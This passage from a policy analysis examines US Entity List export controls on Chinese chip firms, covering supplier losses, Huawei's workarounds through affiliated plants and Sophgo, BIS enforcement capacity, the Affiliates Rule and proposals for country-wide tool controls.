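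iFlytek shows how a listed developer can adapt. In October 2026 it released a language model, Spark-X2.6, that the Global Times describes as based entirely on Chinese computing power. DeepSeek, by contrast, could go back to Nvidia chips when its training run on Huawei's Ascend chips failed. Having that choice is probably the main benefit a model developer got from staying off the list. Listing has not cut developers off from investors, however. Zhipu sold shares to the public in Hong Kong in January 2026, a year after BIS listed it.

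### The cost to American suppliers

American suppliers lose market value when BIS restricts their Chinese customers. *Securing Technological Leadership?* (Crosignani, Han and colleagues, 2024), a study for the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, examined 156 suppliers between 2010 and 2022. In the 20 days after an announcement, their share prices fell 2.5 percent more than general market movements would predict. The average supplier lost $857 million in market value, for a total of $130 billion.

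The study covers three BIS lists: the Entity List, a list of military end users, and the Unverified List of buyers whose legitimacy BIS could not confirm. Leaving out the Unverified List, the mildest of the three, barely changes the share-price result. The $130 billion measures what investors expected on the day, not lost sales. It is the average loss multiplied by 156. That average implies a typical company worth about $34 billion, so a few very large suppliers could strongly influence the total.

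The losses also appear in the suppliers' accounts. Affected suppliers' revenue fell by 8.6 percent and their workforce by 6.6 percent relative to similar exporters to China. Their operating profit fell by a quarter of its usual level, but their investment in plant and equipment did not fall significantly. Over three years, the suppliers did not replace the lost Chinese customers with new ones in the United States or allied countries.

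Some of these losses went beyond what the law required. Suppliers also ended 50 to 75 percent more relationships with Chinese customers that were not on any of the lists, and formed at least 60 percent fewer new ones in China. Crosignani and colleagues suggest that suppliers feared that more firms would be listed or that an unlisted buyer would pass goods to a listed one. Listings therefore affect firms they do not name, so the unlisted firms in the MITRE comparison may have suffered too. If they did, MITRE's estimate understates the full effect.

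Listed Chinese firms coped better with the loss of suppliers than American firms did with the loss of customers. They replaced American suppliers with Chinese ones, and their total number of suppliers did not change significantly. Revenue rose at non-American companies that already supplied them, especially those based in countries allied with the US. The new suppliers' parts may not be as good, so the stable number of suppliers is compatible with the fall in revenue that MITRE found.

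ITIF estimates that American companies lost at least $33 billion in sales to Huawei between 2021 and 2024. A third of Huawei's operating costs used to go to American suppliers, and ITIF assumes that this share fell to 15 percent. It then tests different assumptions about how fast Huawei would have grown and whether it would have moved away from American parts anyway. American exports to Huawei were about $11 billion a year at the time of the listing, so $33 billion is three-quarters of four years' exports at that level.

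That is plausible for sales to Huawei, but the net loss to American industry was probably smaller. Other phone brands took over many of Huawei's customers, and some of them, such as Huawei's former brand Honor, buy American chips. The effect also varied between suppliers. Huawei accounted for 13 percent of revenue at the memory maker Micron and the radio chip maker Qorvo, but only 3 to 4 percent at Texas Instruments.

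ITIF's clearest example of a foreign competitor gaining is Advantest, a Japanese maker of machines that test chips. The controls stopped its American competitor Teradyne from supplying Huawei but did not stop Advantest, so Huawei switched. This shows that a listing achieves little when a company in an allied country sells the same product. Advantest's share of the chip-tester market rose from 43 percent in 2020 to 58 percent in 2024, and Teradyne's fell by about as much. Huawei's switch does not account for the whole shift, because Advantest also benefited from the boom in testing AI chips.

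### Does listing build up China's chip industry?

American chip companies argue that the restrictions hurt their business. In its 2020 annual report, Analog Devices, which makes chips for radio equipment, warned that the restrictions were leading customers to stockpile its products, switch to other suppliers or build up Chinese chip production. The Semiconductor Industry Association, the US industry's lobby group, warned that the August 2020 rule on Huawei would significantly disrupt American chipmakers. ITIF adds that lost sales leave American companies with less money for research.

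Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, called the US chip controls a failure in May 2025 and said Nvidia's share of the Chinese market had fallen from 95 to 50 percent. The share was 34 percent a year later, according to Zhang's figures. But Nvidia's losses are weak evidence about the Entity List, because they come mainly from country-wide controls and from China's pressure on companies to buy Chinese chips.

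The industry's wider argument has good counterarguments. China was already trying to replace American technology, and ITIF itself models a case in which Huawei would have stopped using it by 2027 even without controls. A cost to suppliers also does not show that a policy is a mistake. Crosignani and colleagues cite theoretical work in which controls can benefit the country imposing them even though they hurt some of its firms. Their study measures the cost of the controls but not the security benefit, so it does not show which is larger.

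The industry's case against listing is stronger for ordinary parts that listed firms can easily buy elsewhere than where no good substitute exists, as with TSMC's most advanced plants.

China's government condemns the listings as an abuse of export controls and pays for substitutes. ITIF reports that in 2023 the government chose Huawei, SMIC and the toolmakers AMEC and Naura for extra support without requiring them to meet performance targets. Chip companies can deduct up to 220 percent of their research spending from taxable income. In December 2019 the government told all its agencies to replace foreign hardware and software, including American products, by 2022. Huawei's investment arm, Hubble, has invested in at least 100 start-ups, including makers of chip materials and lithography equipment.

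Huawei's leaders now say the restrictions helped. In June 2026 its chairman thanked the US government for enabling China's chip supply chain "to truly grow" (Udinmwen, 2026, *Huawei executive credits bans for accelerating domestic chip independence*). The company's founder, Ren Zhengfei, said of President Trump in a New York Times interview published on November 26, "Pass on our thanks to him." *Huawei’s Ren Zhengfei on Trump* (Stan, 2026) reports that Ren also expects China to overtake the US in chips, although Epoch AI's estimates put Huawei far behind Nvidia.

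These thanks are partly a negotiating position, since a company under restrictions has reason to call them futile. They may also be partly deserved, because when Huawei lost its American suppliers, Chinese ones gained a large customer that had to help them improve. Listing could therefore hurt Huawei and still strengthen the industry around it. But China's actions suggest it would rather not have the restrictions. Its negotiators made concessions in the trade truce while the US suspended the Affiliates Rule, and CXMT has gone to court to get off a Pentagon list that does not even restrict what it can buy.

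## How do firms get round the list, and can BIS enforce it?

The Entity List restricts firms by name, so a listed firm can still get American technology if someone else places the order. Some of these arrangements are illegal, but others are not.

### New plants next to listed ones

Huawei has relied heavily on chip plants that belong to other companies on paper. *Fab Whack-A-Mole* (Patel, Eliahou Ontiveros and Kundojjala, 2024), a study for SemiAnalysis, estimated that Huawei's network of plants would spend $7.3 billion on foreign chipmaking equipment in 2024, up from almost nothing in 2022. That would make it the world's fourth-largest buyer. More than half of the equipment came from American companies.

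Many of these plants were not on the Entity List. BIS listed PXW, a Shenzhen maker of advanced processors, in December 2022. By late 2024, an unlisted company, Pengjin High-Tech, was building a plant across the street. Pengjin could import nearly all the Western machines PXW needed for 7 nm chips. At SMIC, an overhead track could carry wafers between a listed building and one that was free to import tools for older chips. Satellite images show how close these plants are, but they don't show what moves between them.

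In October 2025, the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party traced the ownership of PXW, two other chip plants (SwaySure and PST) and the equipment maker SiCarrier to an investment company under the Shenzhen government. BIS did not list SwaySure and PST until December 2024, two years after PXW. Between 2022 and 2024, both were among the top 30 Chinese customers of each of the five main toolmakers: Applied Materials, KLA and Lam Research in the US, ASML in the Netherlands and Tokyo Electron in Japan.

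SiCarrier wants to replace those toolmakers. One of its subsidiaries has reportedly built a prototype DUV lithography machine, which SMIC is testing. *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025) reports that Huawei has bought more than $9 billion of tools, both to equip its own plants and to copy. Each foreign machine that reaches an unlisted plant can therefore add to Huawei's production and help SiCarrier build a substitute.

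### Orders through other companies

The 2020 foreign direct product rule stops TSMC from making chips for Huawei only if TSMC knows Huawei is involved. Huawei got round the rule through Sophgo, another Chinese chip designer, which obtained dies for Huawei's AI chips from TSMC. In October 2024 SemiAnalysis described the volume as relatively low, at thousands of wafers. Less than a year later, Patel and colleagues put the total at more than 2.9 million dies.

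Huawei's main AI chip of 2025 used two dies, so 2.9 million dies would be enough for about 1.45 million chips. SemiAnalysis expected Huawei to ship 805,000 AI chips of all kinds that year. So for much of 2024 and 2025, Huawei's AI business depended on TSMC, the supplier its listing was meant to cut off. SemiAnalysis expected the stock of dies to run out by mid-2026. It also believes Huawei was still getting server processors and network switches from TSMC in 2025 through shell companies, which it does not name.

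A listed company can try to get round the list by changing its name, which is much cheaper than building a new plant. Tenco Technology did this twice after it was listed, and Koren and Spicher note that its later names had no apparent connection to the original. Renaming works best for traders in ordinary electronics. It would be harder for a chipmaker, because toolmakers service their machines on site and would probably recognise the customer.

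BIS may suspect intermediaries outside China for years before it can prove anything. American authorities have been investigating the Singapore cloud company Megaspeed since 2024 over whether it diverted Nvidia's AI chips to China, according to The Straits Times' *US blacklists S'pore-based chip firm Megaspeed linked to Nvidia scandal* (2026). BIS listed it in November 2026 with a presumption of denial. Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026) points out that the rule cites a "significant risk" of diversion but does not say that any took place. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing and says it complies with US export controls.

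BIS was late to list Megaspeed. Pereira reports in *US Blacklists Megaspeed Over AI Chip Diversion and Security Concerns* that in May 2025 the Commerce Department asked Nvidia for its records of sales to Megaspeed. Nvidia put Megaspeed on its own no-sell list a month later, about 17 months before BIS listed the company. By then the listing could do little to Nvidia's direct sales, though it still bound resellers and server makers.

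BIS and Chris McGuire, the analyst who compared Huawei's output with Nvidia's, also disagree about what Megaspeed's listing covers. McGuire noted that the entry has no footnote extending it to foreign-made goods. BIS replied that selling Megaspeed any advanced AI chip is unlawful wherever the chip was made, because other rules already give BIS jurisdiction. If so, part of the restriction on Megaspeed comes from the country-wide chip controls rather than from its listing.

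### Where the toolmakers' sales went

Chinese customers spent $38 billion with the five toolmakers in 2024, according to the Select Committee. That was 66 percent more than in 2022 and made up 39 percent of the toolmakers' worldwide revenue. The committee did not investigate whether any of the sales were illegal, and it did not accuse any toolmaker of breaking the law.

It then separated sales to "restricted" firms, meaning those on the Entity List, the Pentagon's 1260H list or a Treasury list that limits investment. The three American toolmakers' sales to already restricted firms fell by 56 percent between 2022 and 2024, to $786 million. In the same period, ASML and Tokyo Electron more than tripled their sales to such firms, to about $4.2 billion. The Dutch and Japanese governments had not matched the Entity List, and the two companies did not need American licences in most cases.

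Lam Research's accounts suggest that other Chinese buyers replaced the restricted ones. Lam's sales to firms that were already restricted fell from 29 percent of its Chinese revenue in 2023 to 7 percent in 2024. Its sales to firms that the US restricted later, by February 2025, rose from about 10 to 52 percent. The two groups' combined share rose from 39 to 59 percent.

The committee suggests that Lam may have shifted sales from restricted firms to substitutes, such as the Huawei-linked plants. That is plausible, but part of the jump may reflect the memory maker CXMT stockpiling tools for itself rather than buying them for a listed firm. The February 2025 group includes CXMT, which was on the Pentagon list but not the Entity List. SemiAnalysis reports that CXMT bought years' worth of tools in 2024 because it expected BIS to list it.

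The committee concluded that listing affects the firms it names but has not sufficiently prevented China from advancing its chip manufacturing. American sales to restricted firms have fallen, which supports the claim that listing affects them. How far China has advanced depends on the type of chip. The committee found that China's capacity for advanced processors has grown only modestly since BIS listed SMIC in 2020 and added country-wide controls in 2022, while its share of the market for older chips has kept rising.

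BIS also licensed many sales, so these required no evasion. Between January 2021 and late 2024, two toolmakers applied for 262 licences to supply SMIC and its affiliates. BIS approved 149 and denied 27, under the lenient terms of SMIC's listing.

### The Affiliates Rule

Before September 2025, a listed firm's subsidiary could escape the restrictions if it was legally distinct and BIS had not listed it too. BIS's *Expansion of End-User Controls to Cover Affiliates of Certain Listed Entities* (the Affiliates Rule) extended the restrictions to subsidiaries at least half owned by listed firms.

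Under its 50 percent rule, BIS adds the listed owners' stakes together, as Mondaq's *BIS issues new 50 percent rule on affiliation* (2025) explains. If one listed company owns 30 percent of a chip plant and another owns 25 percent, the rule covers the plant because their combined stake is 55 percent, even though neither has a majority. The rule also covers any company in which that plant owns half or more.

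Koren and Spicher cite an estimate that the Affiliates Rule added controls on 20,000 companies in China alone, roughly fifteen times the number of Chinese firms that BIS had listed by name. They say it provoked retaliation from China, which announced much wider controls on exports of rare earths (metals used in magnets and chipmaking equipment) ten days after BIS released the rule. Both governments backed down after the Busan truce, and BIS suspended the rule on November 10, 2025, six weeks after releasing it.

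The Bureau of Industry and Security has since extended the suspension to January 10, 2027. China is also keeping its own measures suspended. It imposed them in April 2025, before the rule existed, so they were not a response to it. They include limits on exports of goods with both civilian and military uses, as well as the restrictions on 11 American firms, according to Xinhua's *China extends suspension of export controls on 16 U.S. entities* (2026).

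If the rule returns, it will stop listed firms from buying through subsidiaries they openly own. It will be less effective in the cases described above. PXW, SwaySure, PST and SiCarrier are sister companies under a state investor, so listing one does not restrict the others unless BIS also lists the investor. The rule also would not apply to Sophgo or Megaspeed unless listed firms owned at least half of them. Because it depends on ownership rather than control, Huawei could direct a plant's work without owning enough of it to trigger the rule. The Select Committee wants a lower ownership threshold for chip plants, but warns that Chinese companies can work together without formal corporate links.

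### Does BIS have the staff?

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has a small enforcement staff for the number of firms it has to watch. In its *BIS FY2026 Congressional Budget Submission* (2025), it reported that each enforcement officer was handling an average of 26 cases and another 19 leads, far more than at comparable agencies. BIS asked for $303 million for fiscal 2026, but its budget that year was $235 million, according to Mondaq's *BIS seeks significant funding increase for FY 2027*.

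The administration then asked Congress for a much larger increase. The table draws on that article, on Mondaq's *More guards, no guides* and on a bulletin from the law firm Torres Trade Law.

| | Before the increase | Requested for fiscal 2027 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Total budget | $235 million | $450 million |
| Enforcement funding | $122 million | $301 million |
| Export control officers abroad | 25 | More than 65 |
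| Enforcement agents | – | 290 more |

BIS officers abroad check whether foreign buyers comply with the controls. Their number had already doubled. Axios' *BIS head defends budget hike request* (2025) put it at 12 in June 2025, and even 65 would be few for a list this long.

More money would not solve everything. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that BIS's funding roughly doubled between fiscal 2013 and 2024, while its funded positions rose from 403 to 585. BIS still had no long-term plan for the staff it needed. Licensing also has a backlog. Of the two toolmakers' 262 applications to supply SMIC, 41 were pending when the Select Committee collected the data, though some may have been recent.

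Penalties have become a larger part of enforcement. In July 2025 Cadence, an American maker of chip-design software, agreed to plead guilty and pay about $140 million over sales to a listed Chinese military university. Koren and Spicher counted seven export enforcement actions in the first half of 2026, six of which involved Entity List violations. Bosch was fined $36 million that June for supplying Huawei. In *FY27 BIS Budget*, BIS's head, Jeffrey Kessler (2026), told Congress that penalties before the Trump administration had been "anemic". Commerce Secretary Lutnick said that each agent brings in three to ten times their cost in fines.

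Fines give large Western suppliers a strong reason to check their customers, but they deter a shell company in China much less, because it may have no American business to lose and can close once BIS discovers it.

Some of the biggest failures have little to do with staffing. *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026) reports that an interagency panel had approved the listings before the administration held them back. BIS acted on Megaspeed about two weeks after it became the centre of a public scandal, and after Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had complained about the delay. Senator Pete Ricketts had proposed a bill to force a decision on Megaspeed within 30 days. More agents would help BIS find front companies, but they could not make an administration list those companies during trade talks.

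The Select Committee wants Congress to pay whistleblowers, including insiders in China, and to give BIS better computer systems and more freedom in hiring. It also wants toolmakers to sell only to the final user, inspect plants regularly, notify BIS of shipments and fit suitable machines with location tracking. These measures would shift much of the checking to companies that already visit the plants. Koren and Spicher's main concern is still that the list isn't updated regularly.

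### Controls on tools for every Chinese buyer

The main alternative is to control more tools for all of China, so that BIS no longer has to work out which plant is a front. Sales of ASML's immersion DUV machines show why this appeals to the Select Committee. In late 2023 the Dutch government restricted exports of three newer models to all of China. Chinese orders for two of them, the NXT:2050i and NXT:2100i, fell to zero in 2024. The older NXT:1980i, which can also make 7 nm chips, was still restricted only for certain advanced plants, and Chinese orders for it nearly tripled.

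The comparison is strong because the same company sold all the machines to the same market. Some buyers probably chose the older model because they could no longer get the newer ones, but that substitution is the weakness the committee describes. The committee wants country-wide controls on the older immersion machines, on every tool that can process the 300 mm wafers used for modern chips, and on important components.

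In *The Lithography Loophole* (2026), Ryan Fedasiuk and Julia Torres of the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, propose a country-wide presumption of denial for advanced lithography. They would base the limits on what a machine can do, such as how precisely it aligns layers, instead of what the buyer says it will make. They would also stop ASML from servicing capable machines already in China, which need specialised maintenance about every six months. Ending this servicing could affect production fairly quickly, whereas a sales ban would leave several hundred existing DUV machines running.

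AEI estimates that the roughly 90 immersion machines China bought in 2024 could support several million wafers of 7 nm-class chips. The estimate is closer to a theoretical ceiling than a forecast because it starts from the machines' maximum speed. SemiAnalysis put SMIC's entire capacity for chips at 7 nm and below at 45,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025, or 540,000 a year. Still, the gap suggests that SMIC's main constraint is something other than lithography machines.

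Country-wide controls have loopholes too. SemiAnalysis reports that the October 2022 controls covered CXMT's memory process until 2023, when BIS changed how it measured the chips' features. The same process then fell just outside the limit, and CXMT relabelled it as 19 nm. A rule covering all 300 mm tools would be harder to get round this way, but it would also stop many sales to plants that make ordinary chips.

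The toolmakers object that foreign rivals would take their Chinese business. In 2024 two members of Congress from California warned that some American companies risked a "death spiral". Patel and colleagues dismissed this, pointing out that the toolmakers had near-record revenue and wider profit margins after two years of controls. But they attribute the wider margins mainly to China, so those results are weak evidence of what would happen if the US cut off most Chinese sales. A better reply is that customers would build plants elsewhere if they could not build them in China, as KLA's chief executive and ASML's then chief executive both said.

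Allied governments are a bigger obstacle, because American controls alone would mostly shift sales to ASML in the Netherlands and Tokyo Electron in Japan. Both countries have so far broadly matched the US country-wide controls, but going further would cost them more. ASML earned more than a third of its 2024 revenue in China, and AEI expects its own proposals to cause serious friction with the Dutch government. If diplomacy fails, AEI and the Select Committee would extend the foreign direct product rule to Dutch and Japanese machines. AEI accepts that allies may see this as overreach and that China would probably retaliate.

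Opponents also fear that a wider ban would give a protected market to Chinese toolmakers, whose share of sales in China had already risen from 6 percent in 2020 to 14 percent in 2023. The Select Committee replies that partial controls help these toolmakers more, because Chinese plants can replace one restricted tool at a time while buying everything else abroad. A full ban would force China to replace every type of tool at once. That would probably slow production for several years, but its long-run effect on China's dependence on foreign tools is much harder to predict.

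For AI chips, the US has already moved further towards country-wide controls. Since November 19, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) has required a licence to supply advanced chips to foreign data centres that sell large amounts of computing power to companies based in China. BIS reviews applications case by case, and the rule exempts the recommendation systems that online shops and social media use.

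The rule also requires licences to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, unless the buyer is based in the US or has an American parent. A company like Megaspeed would need a licence even if BIS had never listed it. The rule makes the Sophgo scheme harder to repeat, too. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), chip plants already had to presume that certain advanced chips from unapproved designers were restricted AI chips, and they now have fewer ways to overcome that presumption.

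Enforcement will still depend on finding out who is really using the chips. Data centres have to check who owns and controls their customers, and BIS has to catch the data centres that don't. The rule does not cover chipmaking tools, so an unlisted plant next to a listed one can still import many of the machines that the listed plant cannot.
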